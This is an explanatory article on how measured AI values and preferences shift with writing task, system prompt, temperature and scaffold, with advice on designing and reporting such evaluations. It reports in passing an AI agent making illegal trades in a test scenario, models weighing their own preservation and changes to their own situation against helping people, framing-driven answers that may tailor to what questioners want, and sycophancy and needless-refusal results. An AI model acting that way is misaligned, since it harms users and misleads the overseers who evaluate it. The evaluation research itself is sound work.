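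ChatGPT's memory feature lets it use details from a person's earlier conversations, so two people who ask the same question at the same moment can be using different configurations. The Princeton researchers had each participant ask every question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Judges who did not know which answers were which rated them from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side).

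The researchers asked twice without memory to measure ordinary variation between runs. Answers with and without memory differed by more than this, by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. The Algorithms+Elections Project attributes the slant to what the answers emphasised, as it found no substantial difference in tone or sources. The shift is small, and the researchers expect their figures to change as they refine the analysis. Convovo could not have found this shift through the API, because its requests included no earlier conversations with a voter.

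## Five writing tasks and the preferences models express in them

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued in *Utility Engineering* that large language models have coherent values of their own, which stay the same however a tester words the question. If so, an evaluator could measure a model's values once and expect them to hold in every product built on it. In June 2026, Filip Trhlik and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* by varying the *deployment context*, the task within which a model makes a choice, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. Unlike a persona, a task does not specify who the model should be. The five models kept the broad order of their preferences across contexts, but many individual rankings changed.

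### How to fit utilities to a model's choices

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They showed each of 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, A or B. In most experiments they asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1, and they swapped the order of the options.

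They then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, a statistical method named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It gives each outcome a mean utility μ, which measures how strongly the choices favour it, and a noise term σ, which measures how much its utility varies from one choice to the next. For each choice, the method assumes that both outcomes draw a utility from their own bell curves and that the higher draw wins. The chance of choosing x over y is then

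P(x over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

Φ converts a position on a bell curve into a probability. If x has a mean utility of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a noise term of 1, the model should choose x about 76 percent of the time. Doubling the gap between the means raises this to 92 percent, while doubling both noise terms lowers it to 64 percent.

Software adjusts every μ and σ until the predicted shares match the observed ones as closely as possible. Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the fit has only 1,000 numbers to predict them, so it works well only if the choices are fairly consistent. If a model firmly preferred a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak, no utilities could fit its choices. In the largest models, the chance of such a cycle among three outcomes was below 1 percent. The fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately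 in larger models.

To compare quantities of different goods, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of N units of each good X:

U_X(N) = a ln(N) + b

Setting two such curves equal gives an exchange rate between the goods. GPT-4o's exchange rate by this method is roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The utilities were stable when Mazeika and colleagues changed how they asked the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and placed the question after long records of unrelated programming work. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities correlated strongly across all these versions, and across temperatures the correlation was above 0.99. But none of these changes gave the model a reason to choose differently. The utilities did change when the researchers told a model to answer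 as a named politician, and the correlation between the simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities and the simulated Donald Trump's was only 0.13.

Won and colleagues treat position-lock as a failure of the test, but Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that always answers "A" is expressing indifference, because counting such answers as an even split made the utilities fit better. The better fit is a good reason to average over both orders. The indifference interpretation is harder to accept for Claude Opus 4.8, since it would have to be indifferent about more things when tested through Claude Code than through the raw API.

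Researchers still use the method much as Mazeika and colleagues designed it. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied it to every pair from a set of 144 education scenarios, again at a temperature of 1.

### Country rankings in five contexts

Trhlik and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and collected more than 1.2 million choices. They used five contexts: a neutral prompt, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a script for a vlog (a video diary). In the Reddit version, they first told the model that it was writing a Reddit post. They then gave it two options and told it to write within that task before choosing one. The model could write up to 768 tokens before its final answer. The neutral version contained only the question.

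Trhlik and colleagues' first experiment followed an audit by Kerche and colleagues, who had asked GPT-4o-mini millions of questions comparing places and concluded that it consistently favoured the Global North, broadly the richer countries. Trhlik and colleagues used 15 countries, seven from the North and eight from the South, and asked which of two countries had better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people, a more interesting culture, more democracy or a higher life expectancy.

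They compared every pair of contexts for each model and each of these six traits, which gave 300 comparisons. The choices differed significantly in 37 percent of them. The share was 40 percent for the four subjective traits and still 31 percent for democracy and life expectancy, which have published answers.

The apparent bias towards the North also changed with the writing task. On subjective traits, Llama 3.3 70B ranked Northern countries an average of 2.7 places above Southern ones with the neutral prompt, but only 0.7 places above in vlog scripts. On democracy and life expectancy, it ranked all seven Northern countries above all eight Southern ones in every context. Compared with their own averages, all five models were more favourable to the South in vlog scripts and more favourable to the North with the neutral prompt. An audit that used only a neutral prompt would therefore have found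 more bias towards the North than one that used several kinds of writing.

Mistral, Qwen and Claude leaned towards the South on subjective traits overall. Kerche and colleagues' finding may describe GPT-4o-mini well, but it does not hold for language models in general.

### Context compared with rewording and temperature

Trhlik and colleagues repeated the country experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with reworded prompts and at five other temperatures, to see how much these less meaningful variations would change the answers. The table shows how many comparisons passed their test, which used a threshold of p < 0.05 without correcting for the number of comparisons. About 5 percent should pass at that threshold by chance, even if nothing has changed.

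| What changed | Comparisons | Significant | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | 60 | 22 (37%) | 3 |
| Wording of the prompt | 30 | 3 (10%) | 1.5 |
| Temperature | 150 | 8 (5%) | 7.5 |

The result for temperature is almost exactly what chance would produce, so this test gives no evidence that temperature affected the choices. That fits the small effects of temperature on most political questionnaires. The result for wording is ambiguous, because chance would produce three or more significant results out of 30 about 19 percent of the time. Chance cannot plausibly explain 22 significant results out of 60.

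A second test compared each country's rank and did correct for the number of comparisons. Rewording significantly changed 8.9 percent of the ranks and context significantly changed 35.6 percent, so rewording did affect this model, but much less than context did.

The effect of context also appeared in the repeat runs. Of the 60 comparisons between contexts, 31 were significant with the reworded prompts, and between 25 and 31 were significant at temperatures from 0.2 to 0.8. The main result of 22 was the lowest of the six counts.

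The comparison covers one model, one set of country questions and one alternative wording for each context. A different rewording could have a larger effect, as one did for the same model in Libert and colleagues' insider-trading scenario.

### Fifty outcomes ranked in five contexts

In their second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues fitted utilities to choices among 50 outcomes similar to those Mazeika and colleagues used. The outcomes concerned money, human lives in seven world regions, animals, the powers of AI systems, the model's own preservation, and world events such as a nuclear war.

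The rankings of the 50 outcomes in any two contexts had an average correlation of 0.96. This sounds like near-perfect agreement, but the formula for a rank correlation leaves room for a lot of movement:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of outcomes and d is how many places each one moved. With 50 outcomes, the correlation can be 0.96 even when outcomes typically move about four places. It stays high because every model ranks a cure for Alzheimer's disease far above a nuclear war in every context. The stability checks that Mazeika and colleagues ran could miss small changes for the same reason.

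Trhlik and colleagues found that 60.8 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. The five contexts form ten pairs, so each outcome had ten chances to do so. Of all the pairwise comparisons, 21.9 percent were significant after correction for the number of tests. The average move was 2.5 places out of 50.

| Model | Country comparisons that differed | Outcomes that changed rank | Median shift in utility ratios |
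|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 of 60 | 44% | 1.69× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 of 60 | 60% | 2.15× |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 of 60 | 70% | 2.33× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 of 60 | 60% | 2.49× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 of 60 | 70% | 3.68× |

Trhlik and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more sensitive to context. The smallest model ranks last and Claude ranks first or ties for first on each measure, but five models are too few to establish a trend.

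They also argue that the instability is concentrated in human life and self-preservation, the subjects behind the most alarming conclusions about AI values, but the evidence for self-preservation is weak. That category has only four outcomes, and three of the five models ranked them the same way in every context. Its outcomes changed rank significantly in 22 percent of comparisons, barely more than the 20 percent for money. Animal welfare was the least stable category, at 34 percent.

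### What the shift in exchange rates measures

The claim that exchange rates between outcomes shifted by a median factor of 2.47 comes from the last column of the table. That figure is the average of the five models' medians. To calculate the exchange rates, Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context, then divided one outcome's utility by another's. For each pair of outcomes, they compared the largest of the five contexts' ratios with the smallest. A factor of 1 would mean that context made no difference.

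The factor compares the highest and lowest of five measurements, so it is larger than the typical difference between two contexts, which was 1.55. Random error in the utilities also inflates it. Trhlik and colleagues checked the effects of wording and temperature only for countries, so it isn't clear how much these ratios would vary if the context stayed the same.

The ratios also depend on the choice of zero, which here is "no change". Suppose outcome A has a utility of 3 and outcome B has a utility of 1, so their ratio is 3. If a new context makes "no change" less attractive by 1 and affects nothing else, the utilities become 4 and 2, and the ratio falls to 2 even though the model's preference between A and B has not changed. This may have happened with Mistral, which strongly disfavoured the status quo when writing Reddit posts. Ratios also become very unstable when the utility in the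 denominator is close to zero, and for Mistral the most volatile 5 percent of pairs shifted by a factor of more than 155.

Unlike the exchange rates of Mazeika and colleagues, which compare quantities, these ratios compare utilities. Trhlik and colleagues divided the utility of saving or extending a life by the utility of receiving a large sum of money, and the result varied by a median factor of 1.89 across contexts. They conclude that the monetary equivalent of a human life can nearly double, but that would follow only if utility rose in proportion to money. On a curve of the form a ln(N), doubling the utility of $1,000 takes $1 million, so the amount of money equivalent to a life could change by far more than the ratio does.

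The changes in rank are the better evidence because they don't depend on the choice of zero. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's school essays, preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself ranked above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. The same was true for two regions in its vlog scripts and for none in the other three contexts.

Claude's essays gave more weight to a safety measure that restrains an AI system, as a student's essay on AI risk might, so this example doesn't show self-interest. The seven regional outcomes may also have had similar utilities, in which case a small shift could have moved the AI outcome past most of them at once. Even so, testers who used different contexts would have reached opposite conclusions about which of the two outcomes Claude puts first.

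### Why a neutral prompt is also a context

Mazeika and colleagues asked their questions without setting a writing task. The data give little support for treating answers to this neutral prompt as the model's underlying preferences, which a writing task then distorts. If they were, the rankings in the other four contexts should scatter around the neutral one. Instead, an outcome's rank differed by an average of 2.7 places between the neutral prompt and the other contexts. The same average was 3.0 for Reddit posts and about 2.3 for news articles, school essays and vlog scripts, so only Reddit posts were further from the rest.

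Trhlik and colleagues also analysed the text the models wrote about countries. Answers to the neutral prompt were formal, like the school essays and news articles, and contained more hedging words, such as "perhaps", than answers in any other context. News articles named a winner about halfway through, while neutral answers and vlog scripts usually did so only in the final third.

A bare question with two options looks like an exam or a survey, and both are common in a model's training data. This kind of neutral prompt is useful for comparing models because every tester can reproduce it. But most people use a model for a task, and its answers to a neutral prompt don't predict what it will choose during that task.

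### A changed preference or a guess about the task

A model that picks a different country in a Reddit post may have different preferences in that context, or it may be guessing what such a post would say. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these explanations.

The instructions didn't make clear whose preference the model should express. The reworded Reddit prompt asked the model to write a post "making your case and state which country you prefer", where "you" could refer to the model or to the person who will post the text. The ambiguity is greater for a vlog script, which the user will read aloud in the first person. Some answers also look more like imitation of Reddit users than the model's own preferences. When Claude wrote Reddit posts, it ranked being in debt and a crash in American house prices higher than it did in other tasks. Many people who post on Reddit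 can't afford a house, and a crash is a common wish among people in that position.

Another possibility is that the text the model writes influences its choice, since each sentence changes the probabilities for the next. To test this, Trhlik and colleagues repeated the country experiment on Llama 3.3 70B without letting it write anything before choosing. The prompt still mentioned the Reddit post or other task. The number of significant comparisons between contexts rose from 22 to 41 out of 60, so context mattered even without a draft. But the answers had also become more consistent, which makes small differences easier to detect. The gap between North and South varied across contexts by 1.3 places, down from about 2.

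The same change had a clearer effect on utilities. Without a draft, Qwen3 30B's median shift in utility ratios fell from 2.33 to 1.36, and the share of significant changes in rank fell from 29.4 to 18.8 percent. Much of context's effect on Qwen therefore seems to come from the writing. The rest could be a change in preference or a guess about the task.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could have the model write the post, then ask which option it would choose if the post did not matter. They could also ask it to predict what a typical Reddit user would choose. If the predictions matched the choices in its posts, the simpler explanation would be that the model was guessing what such a user would choose.

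The distinction matters most to anyone who wants to use fitted utilities to predict what an AI agent will do. Mazeika and colleagues found some support for such predictions. When they asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) set a harder test by telling models that they were in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won. Judges then compared work done for an outcome the model ranked highly with work done for one it ranked low. The utilities used to represent the models' preferences had predicted held-out choices with more than 85 percent accuracy, but the study reports a gap between utility and behaviour. A model's consistent answers about its preferences may therefore reveal little about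 what it will work for.

### Framing effects in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic found a similar sensitivity in one of its own models, Claude Mythos Preview. The model's system card (April 2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, includes experiments on the model's preferences about its own situation. In interviews, the model had suggested changes it would like Anthropic to make, such as giving it a say in its own training. Anthropic then had it choose between one of these changes and giving someone minor help, such as saving them a few hours of work.

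The table shows how often three models chose the change to their own situation under three versions of the question.

| Version of the question | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 59% | 47% | 40% |
| Opening that says the model welfare team is asking | 83% | 80% | 45% |
| Note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare | 91% | 90% | 57% |

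In one sentence, the card swaps the 83 and 91 percent figures for Mythos Preview. The order in the table matches the card's main result and its figures for the other two models.

Anthropic asked Mythos Preview each question 30 times with different wordings and option orders, and within a given framing only 8 percent of the answers differed from the model's majority answer. Telling the model who was asking raised its rate by 24 points. As with Llama's country rankings, rewording made much less difference than changing the situation the prompt described.

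Here too, the model is plausibly guessing what the questioner wants, because a welfare team presumably hopes to hear about welfare, and the note about training strongly suggests that a different answer is wanted. The framing mattered less, or at least the preference was clearer, when more was at stake for someone else. Even with the welfare team asking, Mythos Preview chose the change to its own situation only 12 percent of the time when the alternative was to refuse a request that would cause someone minor harm.

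The order of the three models was the same under every framing, so the test can still rank models if they are all asked the same way. Comparing absolute rates also requires consistent framing. In a later system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 is somewhat more willing than earlier models to put helping the user ahead of its own circumstances. Such a difference could come from new weights or from a change in how Anthropic asked.

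Anthropic also had Mythos Preview choose between ordinary tasks from a set of 3,600, using several versions of the question. The rankings from most versions correlated with the standard ranking at between 0.73 and 0.89. The exception was the version that asked for the most helpful task, which had a correlation of 0.48. This is weak evidence of instability, because asking which task is most helpful is different from asking which one the model would like to do.

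Eleos AI Research, an outside group that assessed Mythos Preview for Anthropic, compared the model's stated preferences with its choices. The model was largely consistent in which tasks it said it preferred, but among harmless tasks these statements only weakly predicted its choices. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

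## What a value evaluation should test

Anyone who measures a model's values has to choose a configuration, even if only by leaving every setting at its default. The table shows how much that choice mattered in eight experiments.

| Experiment | Varied | Held fixed | Measured | Size of effect | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen | Temperature and seed | Weights, requests, no system prompt | Refusals by four small models | 18 to 28% of requests got mixed verdicts over 20 answers | Mostly consistency |
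| Kamal and colleagues | Temperature and top-k | Weights, questions | Scores on two political quizzes | None significant | No detectable change in the average |
| Libert and colleagues | Temperature | Weights, scenario | Illegal trades by an AI agent | 5 to 53% of runs for DeepSeek V3.1, near zero for three other models | The average, in some models |
| Röttger and colleagues | Meta's system prompt, on or off | Weights, greedy decoding | Llama 2's full refusals of safe questions | 14 to 38% | The average |
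| The New York Times | Grok's system prompt, by date | Questions (weights uncertain) | Political answers | More than half moved right, a third left | Individual answers, with the overall shift uncertain |
| Bućan and colleagues | Persona | Weights, wording, temperature | Position on a political quiz | 24 to 33 points | The average |
| Won and colleagues | Coding client or raw API | Model, dilemmas | How firmly Claude Opus 4.8 chose, from 0 to 1 | 0.34 to 0.66 | Both |
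| *LLMs Contain Multitudes* | Writing task | Weights, questions | Ranking of 50 outcomes | 61% of outcomes changed rank | Individual ranks, while the broad order held |

Changing the text a model reads usually changed what it answered. Changing the temperature mostly affected how often repeated answers agreed, although DeepSeek V3.1's illegal trades are a serious exception. The effects are hard to rank more finely because the experiments used different models and different measures. For example, 24 points on a political quiz isn't equivalent to 24 percentage points of refusals. The best comparison within one model is in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, where the writing task changed Llama 3.3 70B's choices far more than rewording or temperature did.

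Evaluators disagree about which decoding settings and system prompts to test. Some want to test the weights under one standard setting, others the exact product that people use, and others a range of configurations.

### A standard setting for the weights

The case for a standard setting, such as temperature 0 with no system prompt, is mainly practical. A score means little without others to compare it with, and a comparison is only fair if the testers used the same settings. A company can change a product's prompt every week, but the weights stay the same until the next release. Open weights aren't tied to one product, because anyone can download them and write new instructions.

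*aiXamine* (2026), a suite of safety, security and privacy tests, takes this approach by running each prompt once per model at temperature 0, except in one test that needs several varied answers. OpenAI makes a similar choice for safety reasons. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it tests the model on unsafe requests without the safeguards its products add, to check that the model's "underlying behavior" is good enough. If it is, a deployer who forgets to add a filter does less damage.

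The best objection is that no setting is neutral. *aiXamine* justifies running each prompt once on the grounds that people in real use ask a question once, but they often get a sampled answer. According to *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B samples by default at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.9. The paper also proposes replacing an agent benchmark's single verdict from greedy decoding with the share of the agent's possible courses of action that a judge labels safe. This would distinguish an agent that fails one time in five from one that never fails.

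A generic prompt can also distort a test. In *Augur*, Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026) asked a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B for decisions on 11 business cases with known outcomes. It got none right with a generic prompt and 73 percent right with the product's prompt, because the generic prompt led it to propose actions outside the five that the scoring allowed. The test was small and measured accuracy rather than values, but a values questionnaire with fixed answers could fail in the same way.

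A standard setting can be useful without being neutral. Chemists report boiling points at one standard pressure, and can still use them to work out which liquid boils first. The analogy holds for models only if their ranking stays the same when the configuration changes, and Anthropic's own results include a case where it didn't.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test with harmful requests in seven languages. Anthropic sent the requests through the API, both without a system prompt and with the one from claude.ai, its chat product. The table gives the share of responses that did not help with the harm.

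| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |

Fable 5.1 came last without a system prompt and tied for first with its claude.ai prompt. The models may have had different claude.ai prompts, so Fable 5.1 may just have had a better one. Even so, someone who used the API figures to choose among the claude.ai models would have avoided one of the two safest.

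Comparisons over time can be unreliable even when the configuration stays the same. OpenAI warns that scores from older system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Anthropic's figures for older models also change when it updates its tests.

### The configuration that users meet

People who want to test the exact configuration argue that users interact with the whole product, including its prompt, tools and serving software, and never with the weights alone. For refusals, Kadadekar recommends "exact-stack validation", which includes running the test at the batch setting the service uses.

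Gringras (2026) makes the most detailed case for this position in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which scored 60,112 answers from six leading models for bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals. Each model answered directly through the API and inside three *scaffolds*, programs that organise a model's work. One scaffold had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and another used several agents. The third, *map-reduce*, split each question into parts, gave them to separate workers and combined the results.

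The first two scaffolds each lowered average safety scores by only 0.8 percentage points. Map-reduce lowered them by 7.3 points, or about one more failure in every 14 answers. The choice of scaffold explained just 0.5 percent of the variation in outcomes, but averaging obscured large changes in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that safety must be tested in each specific configuration.

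Some of the map-reduce effect may come from the test questions. Many were multiple choice, and splitting them usually removed the options, so the workers answered an open question and a final step turned their answers into a choice. When Gringras compared the two formats, models scored 19.6 points better on sycophancy with open questions, although the formats also needed different scoring methods. Users who type open questions would not see this part of the effect, because their questions have no options to remove. The experiment is therefore good evidence for testing the exact configuration, provided the test also uses the kind of question its users ask.

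The main weakness of a product test is that its result holds only until the next prompt edit. xAI has changed Grok's political answers overnight. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with a "near-final" version of its claude.ai prompt, so even the launch-day figures may reflect slightly different instructions from the ones users got. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's replacement just 69 days later.

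A deployer can retest after every system prompt edit if the test is small. An 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 5 to 10 percent requires about 430 answers before the edit and 430 after. Outsiders often can't see when a prompt changes, so they would have to repeat the test on a schedule. The questions also have to cover the behavior the edit affected, such as replies in hostile threads in Grok's case.

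### A range of configurations

Bućan and colleagues think a single position on a political map barely matters, because instructions will move the model away from it. They want audits to report how far a model moves, whether it moves equally in all directions, when stronger wording stops moving it further, and how low prompts can push its refusal rate. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* makes a similar argument about preferences, which it calls "context-conditioned measurements". It warns that a safety guarantee from one framing gives limited assurance in another.

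*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) shows how badly a result from one setting can carry over to another. Using questions with known answers, Doula and Mühlhäuser studied a method that gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The method uses trial questions to work out how large the sets must be to contain the right answer 90 percent of the time. They ran eight small models in 12 configurations, combining three levels of numerical precision with four temperatures.

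In one comparison, the models ran at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. When the trial questions used the same configuration, the sets contained the right answer 90.2 percent of the time. When the trial questions used a different configuration, the figure fell to 63.9 percent on average and 50.8 percent at worst. The effect varied by model and dataset, and sometimes the sets contained the right answer more often than intended when the configurations didn't match.

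Nobody can test the full range of values a model might show, because there is no limit to the system prompts a deployer could write. The width of the measured range also depends on the prompts the tester picks, so a bank would learn little about its customer service bot from a test that used twelve political personas.

Chance also widens the range of results across configurations. Suppose a model refuses 20 percent of requests in all 48 configurations, and a tester measures each one with 100 fresh requests. Each measured rate has a standard error of 4 points, so the highest and lowest will typically differ by about 18 points even though the configuration has no effect. A tester who reports a range should therefore also run one configuration repeatedly and report how much its results differ.

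Doula and Mühlhäuser sensibly suggest choosing what to test based on what the tester knows about deployment. If the configuration is fixed and known, they recommend testing that one. If deployment follows a stable mix, the tester can pool results across it. If the configuration is unknown, the tester has to look for a result that holds in the worst case.

The same reasoning applies to values. A company about to release a product should test the product itself. A researcher who wants to rank models needs to test them all in a common setting, and preferably in a second one to check that the ranking holds. Saying that a model leans left is a claim about every way of running it, so it needs evidence from a range of configurations.

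### What OpenAI and Anthropic test

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions that covers each of 100 topics from five political angles. The GPT-5 thinking model graded the answers for five kinds of bias, such as one-sided coverage and opinions the tested model presented as its own. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than their predecessors.

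OpenAI's published description of its test doesn't give the temperature, system prompt, reasoning effort or number of answers per question, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came only from the new weights. OpenAI also excluded web search because it involves separate systems for finding and selecting sources. Excluding search makes the test easier to interpret, but in Convovo's election test, search had a large effect on whether Grok would name a candidate.

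OpenAI also applied its grading method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all answers showed signs of political bias. This check is useful because it covers the configurations people actually use. However, OpenAI says the figure is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare. If one in a thousand questions were politically slanted, 0.01 percent of all answers could be as many as 10 percent of the answers to those questions.

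Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is more specific about settings. It tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides and scored whether each model helped both sides equally well.

| Model | Reasoning | System prompt | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Lowest setting | None | 97% |
| Grok 4 | On | xAI's | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Off | claude.ai's | 95% |
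| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Off | claude.ai's | 94% |
| GPT-5 | Low | None | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No such mode | Meta's | 66% |

When Anthropic compared models on political even-handedness, it ran Claude with the claude.ai system prompt, to which it had recently added instructions to be even-handed about politics, and ran GPT-5 with no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can "appreciably influence" the results, so part of Claude's lead over GPT-5 may come from the prompt. Anthropic also tested Claude with reasoning on and found no significant improvement. It doesn't report Claude's score without the system prompt, or any model's temperature. It did publish its questions and grading instructions, so outsiders can test any of the models that are still available with and without a system prompt.

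The choice of grader mattered most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one was neutral but didn't do what the user asked, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main grader, marked such pairs as uneven. Llama 4's 66 percent therefore depends partly on how the grader treats an evasive answer.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 comes closer to the kind of testing the evidence supports, because it reports results on harmful requests with and without the product's system prompt. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately throughout 60 percent of conversations without a system prompt and 94 percent of those on claude.ai. A companion app built on the API without safety instructions would start closer to 60 percent.

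Neither figure describes the complete product, because Anthropic switched off the additional safeguards it uses in production. Anthropic also combines results with reasoning on and off for models that let users choose, which could hide a difference between the two settings.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card combines results from different configurations. The main tests of unsafe requests ran without product safeguards, but the tests for users under 18 included protections for teenagers. Even a developer with access to every setting can publish a result for a configuration it didn't mean to test. On September 22, 2026, nearly three weeks after publication, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

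OpenAI generally treated safety results for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more parallel computation. It tested Pro separately only where it judged that this setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. This saves money, but Gringras's map-reduce results show how hard it can be to predict which settings will matter for which model.

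### Covering 48 configurations with 12

Suppose a tester wants to study an open-weight model at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1) and with three system prompts (none, a product's prompt and a cautious one). The tester also wants to compare reasoning on and off, and the tester's own server with a hosting company's. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 configurations. With 200 requests per configuration and 20 answers to each request, the full experiment would take 192,000 answers for one model.

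A *fractional design* tests only some of the combinations, chosen so that every setting appears alongside many different values of the others. The table shows one with 12 configurations. Each cell gives the reasoning setting and the route.

| Temperature | No prompt | Product's prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off, own server | Off, host | On, own server |
| 0.3 | On, host | On, own server | Off, host |
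| 0.7 | On, own server | On, host | Off, own server |
| 1 | Off, host | Off, own server | On, host |

Each prompt appears once at every temperature and once with every combination of reasoning and route. To estimate the effect of reasoning, the tester compares the six configurations that have it on with the six that have it off. The two groups don't have quite the same mix of temperatures, so the tester should fit all the effects together:

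y = m + a_temperature + b_prompt + c_reasoning + d_route + error

Here y is the refusal rate or other score in one configuration, m is a baseline, and each other letter is the amount that a setting adds to the baseline. This statistical model has eight separate numbers to estimate, and 12 configurations are enough for that.

If the tester also collects five answers per request instead of 20, the total falls to 12,000 answers, a sixteenth of the original. Assuming the effects simply add up, the margin of error for the effect of reasoning on the average refusal rate would be at most about two percentage points.

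That margin applies only to the 200 requests in the test. For requests in general, the uncertainty in one configuration's average depends on how the tester divides the answers between new requests and repeats:

(standard error)² = B/m + W/(m·n)

In this formula, m is the number of requests and n is the number of answers to each. B measures how much the refusal rate differs between requests, and W measures how much repeated answers to the same request differ. Suppose the overall refusal rate is 30 percent, with B = 0.15 and W = 0.06, and the tester can collect 1,000 answers.

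| Requests | Answers to each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2.8 points |
| 50 | 20 | 5.5 points |

New requests improve an estimate of an average more than repeats do, but measuring a flip rate requires repeats. A reasonable compromise is to ask most requests once and a random tenth many times. Repeating only borderline requests would exaggerate the flip rate.

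The 12 configurations include every pair of settings at least once, but a failure that occurs only with a particular combination of temperature, prompt and reasoning setting has a one in two chance of being covered. If it also depends on the route, the chance falls to one in four. When one configuration gives a strange result, the tester has to run some similar configurations to find out which combination of settings caused it.

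Effects can also cancel out across settings. If the cautious prompt raised refusals by 20 points with reasoning on and lowered them by 20 with it off, the prompt's fitted effect would be close to zero. Testers should also fit each AI model's results separately, because pooling Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 would have hidden most of map-reduce's effect on each. Rare failures are easy to miss with only five answers per request.

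The largest gap is probably in the choice of prompts, because three can't represent everything a deployer might write. Prompts have usually changed measured values more than temperature has, so testing six prompts at two temperatures would often be a better use of the same 48 combinations. Agents may be an exception, given how much temperature changed DeepSeek V3.1's trading.

Most of the configurations in this grid aren't available for some closed models. Claude Fable 5.1 always reasons and rejects custom temperatures, so a tester has only four configurations: three prompts through the API and the one that claude.ai uses. GPT-6 Sol accepts a custom temperature only through the API with reasoning off. That gives 12 configurations with reasoning off, three with reasoning on, and at most two in ChatGPT. These are few enough for the tester to run them all. If one of the API prompts is a copy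 of the product's own, comparing the answers from the API and the product shows how much the rest of the product changes them.

### What others need to repeat a test

Missing details can make even a careful test impossible to repeat. The experiment in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) used a temperature of 0.2 but left top-p, top-k and the seed at the hosting company's defaults. The researchers report that they did not keep a record of the model revision, level of compression or server hardware. Their software also added a short instruction to Qwen's system message to turn off reasoning. Because the system message was never completely empty, they call one condition "no safety prompt". Repeating that condition with an empty message would test a different configuration.

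A report of a value evaluation should include at least:

- The model's exact name and revision, the dates of the test, and the level of compression if known
- The access route, including the host and the version of any app, client or scaffold
- The full system prompt, any text that software added to it, and the number of input tokens the provider counted
- The temperature, top-p, top-k, seed and length limit, and whether the tester set each one, left it at its default or sent a value that the service ignores
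- The reasoning setting, and the share of prompts on which the model actually reasoned
- The tools available to the model, with copies of any web pages it read
- The exact questions, their language, the answer format and the order of the options
- The number of answers to each question, with refusals and unreadable answers counted separately
- The grader's name, settings and instructions, and how often it agrees with people. In Gringras's data, a keyword search for refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings
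- The raw answers, and the results for each question and configuration as well as the average.

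## Who answers for a shift caused by configuration

No single party has all the information needed to explain a shift caused by configuration. The developer knows how it trained the model but not how thousands of other companies will instruct it, and the person reading an answer may not know that any instructions exist. The person affected by such a shift often can't tell whom to ask about it.

### What each party can see, change and test

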